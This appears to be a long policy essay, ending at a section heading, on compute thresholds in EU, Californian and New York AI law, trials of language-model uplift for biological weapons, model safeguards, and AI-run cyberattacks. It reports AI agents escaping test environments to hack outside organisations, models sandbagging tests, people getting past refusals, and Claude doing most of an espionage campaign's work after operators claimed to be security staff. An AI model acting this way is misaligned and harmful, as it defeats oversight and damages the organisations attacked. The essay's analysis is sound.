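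*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on criteria that include how many businesses use it, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The threshold is therefore a starting point in law, but it matters more in practice than the other criteria because a company can check it itself.

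The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. A regulation of 20 July sets out how the Commission will carry out its own evaluations, according to the law firm Sorainen.

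The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests showed the office now expected the paperwork to be ready.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these agents had escaped from test environments. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions,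 which arguably includes an agent breaking into a real company's computers.

The AI Office may also be too small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people work on general-purpose models alone by 2030.

The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but did not change the 10^25 threshold. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU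 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but in April it had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

### California and New York

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which still applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

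New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one, much closer to California's law, in March 2026. Both states' laws count the compute used for later tuning as well as for the original training run, and both put their heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law firm Davis Polk compares the two laws in detail.

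A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside testers and how it secures unreleased weights. Neither legislature set a standard for how safe a model has to be, so the laws mostly hold a company to its own promises. This lets precautions change as researchers learn more, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

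Under these laws, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escaping its developer's control. The laws don't count a model's output of information that is already public, a limit similar to the idea of uplift.

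All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a short report with each new model and report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so under either law a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model.

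In New York, large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. The department can write further regulations, a power no Californian agency has under SB 53. Unlike New York's act, SB 53 protects whistleblowers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of whether the definitions need updating.

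The fines are small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 million on compute and infrastructure every thirteen minutes. The first version of RAISE allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to a tenth (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A published framework may still benefit the public despite the small fines, because a company that ignores it leaves evidence for other lawsuits. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

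Both states also face opposition from the federal government. A week before Hochul signed the first version of RAISE, President Trump issued an order that proposed lawsuits against states with "onerous" AI laws. Congress could still override such laws.

### How many models each threshold catches

In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model that had officially passed the EU's threshold, Inflection-2, and several others that probably had, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) puts the number at more than 30 by May 2026, although another post on the same site gives 12. The higher figure is more believable, but it is probably still too low, because the developers of the largest models rarely publish how much compute they used. In April Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The total will probably be between 40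 and 100 by December.

Some models are very close to the threshold. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, at about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds it only because the company trained it on slightly more than 35 trillion tokens.

By July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A year later, Grok 4 used five times that amount. Frontier training runs have been growing so fast that most of the main models leading American developers released in 2026 are likely above 10^26. If five to eight companies have each trained two to four such models, the total is about ten to thirty. The Chinese models with published figures are all far below 10^26.

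The biological threshold covered one known model in mid-2024 and would cover more today if the order were still in force. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, or 22 times the threshold.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds by comparing compute with the other things a regulator could measure. They admit that compute is only loosely linked to ability, and ability only loosely to risk, which makes compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. But compute is harder to game than test scores, because a developer that uses less of it to stay under a threshold will normally get a weaker model, while one that wants a lower test score can simply train for it.

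Before training begins, a developer also knows how much compute it will use, so a regulator can ask for strong security before there are any weights to steal. Capability tests give results only during or after training.

Outsiders can check the figure as well. Suppose a cloud company has rented a customer 100 million hours of H100 time. At 40 per cent of full speed those chips could have done:

10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

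Without looking at the model or its data, the cloud company can see that its customer may have passed the American threshold. It can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one model, trained ten or ran a chatbot, so somebody still has to ask the customer.

Finally, the few companies that can afford to reach a high threshold can also afford the paperwork. This argument weakens with time, because the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. It is already weak for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because that much compute costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, which a good start-up can afford.

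### Hooker's critique

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that governments had chosen thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP without evidence that danger begins at either. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as the Llama model and, by the usual formula, took about five times as much compute to train (about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 7.2 × 10^23).

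Hooker prefers thresholds that change as the field changes, along with an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold is only a first filter. They compare it to American pollution rules that require a fuller study when a contaminant reaches a certain concentration.

That answers Hooker well on the 2023 order, which only required reports. It is less convincing for the EU, where a provider above the threshold must also reduce risks. To address this, Heim and Koessler propose that the code of practice, which explains how to comply, vary the precautions according to test results. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that a single compute threshold departs from the Act's original, technologically neutral approach of regulating AI systems by how people use them.

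### What has changed since the thresholds were set

EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, the three years since then equal four doublings, or 16 times the compute. A model trained today with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, should then perform like one trained in 2023 with about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 14 times the threshold.

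To keep covering models of the same ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A run that size costs under half a million dollars, so hundreds of small companies and laboratories might come under the rules. Heim and Koessler answer that the threshold need not fall that quickly, because hospitals, banks and governments can improve their defences in the meantime. They also read the Act as aimed at the most advanced models of the day, which would mean raising the threshold. This seems right if the purpose is to spot new dangers, since those should appear first in the largest models. But a higher threshold doesn't help with a danger that regulators have already found, because a worrying ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 is no safer when it takes only 6 × 10^23 in 2026.

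Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, makes compute thresholds harder to apply. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, since later stages had taken at most about 14 per cent as much compute in any language model they knew of. That advice is now out of date, as xAI says it used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. The EU and both states count the later stages. But a developer can continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model improves, and may not know at the start whether the total will exceed the threshold.

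No threshold counts inference compute, which a user can increase at will. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10^13. If a user asks for a thousand attempts of 50,000 tokens each and keeps the best, the total is 3.7 × 10^18, or 50,000 times as much. A single H100 can do this in well under a day, and the extra attempts can greatly improve results on problems with checkable answers. Heim and Koessler doubted that enhancements after pre-training would let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, and noted that some work better on larger models. They suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin, and testing models with every enhancement switched on. The margin is sensible, but the lower threshold brings back the problem of catching small companies.

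Distillation is the hardest of these problems to fix. A distilled model gets some of the benefit of the original's training compute, but only the original's developer did those operations. The first version of RAISE covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold. The original's safeguards don't necessarily pass to the copy, though defenders of thresholds can say that the copy is usually less capable than the original, which regulators have already had a chance to examine.

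### Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and xAI's Grok 4, which score about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, show how these problems combine. Kimi uses about 32 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little over half the EU's threshold. Grok 4, which came out six months earlier, used about fifty times the threshold. The EU Act therefore presumes that Grok 4, but not Kimi, has systemic risk. Under California and New York law, only Grok 4 is a frontier model.

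Six months of ordinary progress in algorithms explains only a factor of 1.6 in the 86-fold gap between the two models. Moonshot's alleged distillation of Claude may explain some of the rest, as may error in the Grok estimate.

Kimi might still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The EU counts compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating training data, and another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of that would be enough. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures whether Moonshot used that much. If it didn't, the Commission could still designate the model because of its abilities. Regulators in California and New York have no such power and would have to wait for their legislatures to change the definition.

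### Capability tests

A law could instead apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things, regardless of how much compute was used to train it, which is closer to what worries governments. Article 51 already allows this, since a model counts as having systemic risk if suitable "indicators and benchmarks" show that it has high-impact capabilities.

Testing a model's abilities is difficult. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and failing to get a dangerous answer doesn't prove that the model can't give one. A company can pick the tests that suit it. A model might also deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. And if every developer had to run thorough tests to find out whether the law applied, small companies would have to pay for testing that the compute threshold now spares them.

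For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would reserve thorough tests for models that have passed a compute threshold. They also considered "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms by counting the operations an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. They advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreed measure of performance and a company's figure could reveal its trade secrets.

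The two-stage approach works well for models above the threshold but misses capable models below it, like Kimi. The simplest addition would be a cheap public benchmark, with a closer look at any model that scores as well as last year's best models. Developers could try to score badly on purpose, but they also want high scores to advertise to customers.

### Revenue and spending

Lawmakers can also regulate the company rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argued that much of the risk depends on how a developer behaves, including how it guards its model weights and uses unreleased models, and that a test based on the company would last longer than one tied to a particular way of training. They suggested applying the rules to companies that spend above a set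 amount on AI research and development.

California and New York combine the compute threshold with a revenue test. The test exempts small companies from the stricter rules and is easy to check because accountants already audit revenue, but it also exempts well-funded companies that have no revenue yet. A start-up could raise $2 billion and spend $100 million of it training a model above 10^26 FLOP before earning any revenue. It would have to publish a short report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, and the fines in both laws apply only to large developers.

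The first version of New York's law would have covered that start-up as it grew, because it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test to match California. Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a company can build, but it is harder to audit because a regulator would have to decide whether failed experiments count and how to price chips that the company owns rather than rents.

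## Trials of whether language models help people make biological weapons

Compute thresholds identify models that may be dangerous. Developers and officials most often test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that a frontier developer had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

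Biology comes first mainly because the worst case is so bad: an infectious disease can spread around the world from one release, while a bomb harms the people near it. Defence also costs far more than attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) say in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the think tank RAND, that a university laboratory might recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion.

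Such attacks have been very rare, though. Mouton and colleagues count 36 in a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and those 36 killed an average of one person for every four attacks. Because there is almost no record from which to judge how much a language model would change the risk, researchers instead recruit volunteers, give some a model and the others only the internet, and measure the difference in how well they do, which is called the uplift.

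In most of these trials, participants produce written work, such as a plan or answers to questions, which tests whether a model helps them find and use information. In a few, participants work in a laboratory, which also requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Someone without those skills could write a good plan but fail to carry it out.

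### The early trials

RAND used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. Each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks to plan an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security then graded the plans from 1 to 9 for how workable they were.

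Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time, so the result is not evidence that they helped or hurt. Every plan had serious flaws. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

One of the two models refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. The trial therefore partly measured that model's safeguards rather than its knowledge. The best plan came from an extra team whose members were good at getting around refusals, but they had learned most of their biology from published papers.

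OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4. To avoid refusals, it gave those biologists a special version that answered dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could have detected only a very large effect. Participants also found dangerous information online more easily than OpenAI's staff had expected.

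Anthropic got a similar result in 2024 with 30 experts and Claude 3, according to a comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In 2024, it was reasonable to think that language models gave people little help beyond what a search engine provided.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

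By early 2025, models had much more knowledge of biology. That April, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC reported that models could outperform virologists with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. They used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions cover why an experiment has gone wrong and what to do about it. The test has 279 questions, 172 of them with images, and excludes openly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results on it.

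Each question gives a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guesses on a list of five would be right one time in 32. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged about 22 per cent, which is much better than guessing.

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of those virologists, as METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, looked only at the questions without images. The best model's score on these had risen more than fourfold since November 2022, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

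A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is good evidence that a model can advise a specialist, but weaker evidence that it can help a beginner, because virologists wrote the questions and included the details that matter. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, or notice when the model's answer is wrong.

### Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's decision of May 2025

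Anthropic had to decide what results like these meant before releasing Claude Opus 4. Its policy sets AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with stricter protections than the one below. ASL-3 is for models that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In a trial that Anthropic reported with Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 per cent, the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. The Opus 4 group's average was about 2.5 times that of the internet group, compared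 with 1.5 times for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. All the participants still made mistakes that would have caused their plans to fail.

Anthropic concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and that one of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was just inside the acceptable range. But no participant in this trial could have reached an uplift of 5 times, because the internet group scored 25 per cent and a perfect plan would have scored only four times that.

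Other tests gave mixed results. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 over three days thought it substantially raised the risk in some parts of the process. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far below the 27 that would have worried Anthropic.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had not established that the model needed the protections but could no longer rule it out. Jared Kaplan, one of the researchers behind the scaling laws and by then a senior scientist at Anthropic, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that people using Opus 4 had done significantly better than those using Google or earlier models.

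This seems a sensible response to weak evidence. A written exercise with so few people couldn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous, but a company that waited for proof would have to release the model first and find out afterwards. The weakness is that Anthropic wrote the policy, set the limits, judged the results and reserved the right to go back to lighter protections.

Anthropic has since run similar trials on people with doctorates in biology. In late 2025, participants scored about twice as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of 33 people for Claude Mythos Preview, those with a model averaged 64 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for those without one. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the participants' plans was fully workable.

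### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 tested beginners using much the same models, from the first half or summer of 2025, and had very different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models got a little over 17 per cent right, about three and a half times the roughly 5 per cent for those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the usual summary that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

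On VCT, novices with models scored 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for novices without them and 22 per cent for the experts. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Models gave no advantage on only one set of tasks, a long virology problem for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result harder to interpret, but it suggests that much of the advantage elsewhere came from finding the right information.

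Almost 90 per cent of the people using models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hindered dangerous use. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since safeguards are probably less likely to block an exam question than a request for help with a weapon.

A research group called Active Site ran the laboratory trial, which is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone and without instruction on five tasks that resembled steps in building a virus. The virus they had to produce was harmless. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One could use models from Anthropic,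 Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and the other had only the internet. The graders didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

The other results were more favourable to the models. Model users had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of model users succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more model users than internet users reached the step. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical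 task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 times.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants with access to language models had a lower opinion of them in week eight than in week two, while participants without access became more confident that a model would have helped.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone | Statistically significant? |
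|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Attack plan | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9 | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written research tasks | Biologists 0.88 points higher out of 10, students 0.25 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Acquisition plan | 63% against 25% | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computing tasks | Over 17% against about 5% | Yes |
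| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6% | No |

The written trials differ mainly in the age of the models they tested. The 2023 models gave little or no help, while the 2025 models gave a lot. Refusals explain some of the change, because RAND's teams used models with safeguards on and Anthropic's volunteers used models without them. But scores on the VCT, which involves no volunteers, also rose steeply over the same period, so most of the improvement is probably real.

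The laboratory result is harder to interpret because so few people in either group succeeded. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models handle dangerous biology questions, makes the same point. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish the main tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could easily have missed a moderate effect, so people are wrong to cite its finding of "no significant difference" as proof that models don't help beginners.

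The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 models almost certainly gave much less than a fivefold uplift.

The user's experience also matters. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, while novices often can't do either. In OpenAI's trial, the biologists gained more than the students, but the biologists also had the version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners.

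Real cases also suggest that trained people are a concern. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have contributed to a weapon. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a newsletter article by a physician, discusses these cases. Governments worry about novices because there are so many of them, but someone with a biology degree starts much closer to success. The Active Site trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience in the main techniques, so it doesn't show how much a model would help such a person in a laboratory.

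### Are skill and materials the real barriers?

Sceptics say that chatbots mainly make it easier to find information, which was never the main obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even state programmes with money and large staffs struggled, because the know-how belongs to teams that have worked together for years and is hard to pass on in writing. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a place to work without attracting attention.

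The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, an often-cited example, had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon in the 1990s. Mouton and colleagues attribute that failure to a lack of understanding of the organism, the kind of knowledge a good model might provide.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) answer the sceptics in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They write for SecureBio, whose contributors to the article have about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers many different skills, and that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic ones. If they are right, it would be unwise to rely on attackers' inexperience for protection.

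The trials partly support them. In a small Anthropic pilot in 2024, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. Over half of Active Site's internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit skill.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, went back to the transcripts to find out what stopped most people in the harder tasks. The models had frequently given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kinds of problem. If bad advice rather than clumsiness caused many of the failures, the next trial could turn out quite differently with better models, and the Active Site result may not stay reassuring for long.

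The sceptics' argument about materials is stronger. Active Site gave its volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and split the work into separate tasks, yet only about 6 per cent finished the main ones. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and join the steps together. Anthropic points out that materials are getting cheaper and easier to buy, but none of these trials tested whether a model helps people obtain them in practice.

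### Safeguards on the models

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections rely mainly on classifiers, which are separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of biological content in real time. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable requests, and had a model generate many examples of each. The protections are aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past all the safeguards. An attacker would need help over weeks or months, so getting a single answer past the safeguards would be of little use.

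Other systems review conversations afterwards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. These outsiders have found a few that may work, and Anthropic says it has fixed them. The classifiers also block some legitimate questions, so Anthropic exempts vetted research organisations from parts of the system. ASL-3 also tightens security for the model's weights. It limits how fast data can leave the company's network and requires a second person to approve sensitive access. Anthropic says these measures would not stop a determined foreign government.

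OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as a high-risk model for biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had said the month before that he expected some successors of o3 to reach that level, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated detection backed by human reviewers, who can suspend accounts and, in extreme cases, tell the police. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a plan to give wider access to vetted people working on vaccines, diagnostics and early warning. Some companies have also slowed public access to agents that can operate specialised biology software, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

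None of these measures helps once someone else has the weights. Developers can instead filter the training data, removing text on dangerous biology before the model learns from it. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests, and it was hard to teach them the missing material afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a larger model might infer some of the missing material from ordinary biology. Filtering looks most useful for models that a developer intends to release openly.

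### Screening DNA orders and testing models

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from companies. Companies that screen these orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is and have a specialist review anything suspicious. Screening works whether the buyer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, and it controls access to materials, which the sceptics say are the real barrier.

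The value of screening depends on every company taking part, since a buyer can order from one that doesn't screen. Screening software also has to keep up with the models. In one of Anthropic's tests in 2025, the Claude 4 models could produce designs that would work or designs that would pass a screen, but never designs that would do both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median human expert on a test of getting past screening.

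American rules have moved slowly. A 2024 federal framework told researchers with government funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July promised stronger screening, which Anthropic welcomed, but in September 2026 Gounder still pointed to gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. British government guidance published in October 2024 asked companies to check orders and customers but did not require it. A company that screens carefully therefore bears a cost that a careless competitor can avoid, which is a good argument for making screening compulsory.

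Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of the Commerce Department) and the UK AI Security Institute, have also tested Anthropic's models before release under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic says it benefits from this because governments know things about hostile groups' plans that companies don't.

Testers in both countries struggle to get informative results in time. Volunteers in Active Site's laboratory trial finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, after developers had replaced most of the models tested. A written test takes days and can be ready before a release, but it is a much weaker measure of what a person could do in a laboratory.

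## AI-run cyberattacks and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Researchers have to use trials with volunteers to estimate the biological danger, because there have been almost no biological attacks to study. Hacking is easier to study because criminals and spies break into computers every day. Since 2025, Anthropic and Google have published accounts of real attacks in which a language model did much of the work. A person who meant harm was behind each of these attacks. The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems without a malicious user are a different kind of risk.

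### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

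In earlier cases, hackers had mostly asked a chatbot for advice or pieces of code. This time the operators picked a target and Claude did most of the rest, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. Anthropic estimates the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms, whose staff do many of the same things with the system owner's permission.

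The estimate of 80 to 90 per cent covers only the attacks themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Claude's results also included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them.

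Several security specialists said the report lacked detail. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Beaumont also said that existing defences could detect everything the report described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks the model had sped up. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that Claude's invented results might explain the attacks' low success rate.

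Outsiders can't check the attribution to China either. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model when the model's owner was likely to catch the group, and wondered whether the hackers wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than any Chinese model they could use.

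These doubts are about who carried out the attack and how well it worked, so they weaken less Klein's more modest claim that one operator with a model can do roughly the work of ten people. That would worry a government even if every technique was old, because the supply of skilled hackers has always limited how many places a hostile state can attack at once.

### The automated attack that Google reported

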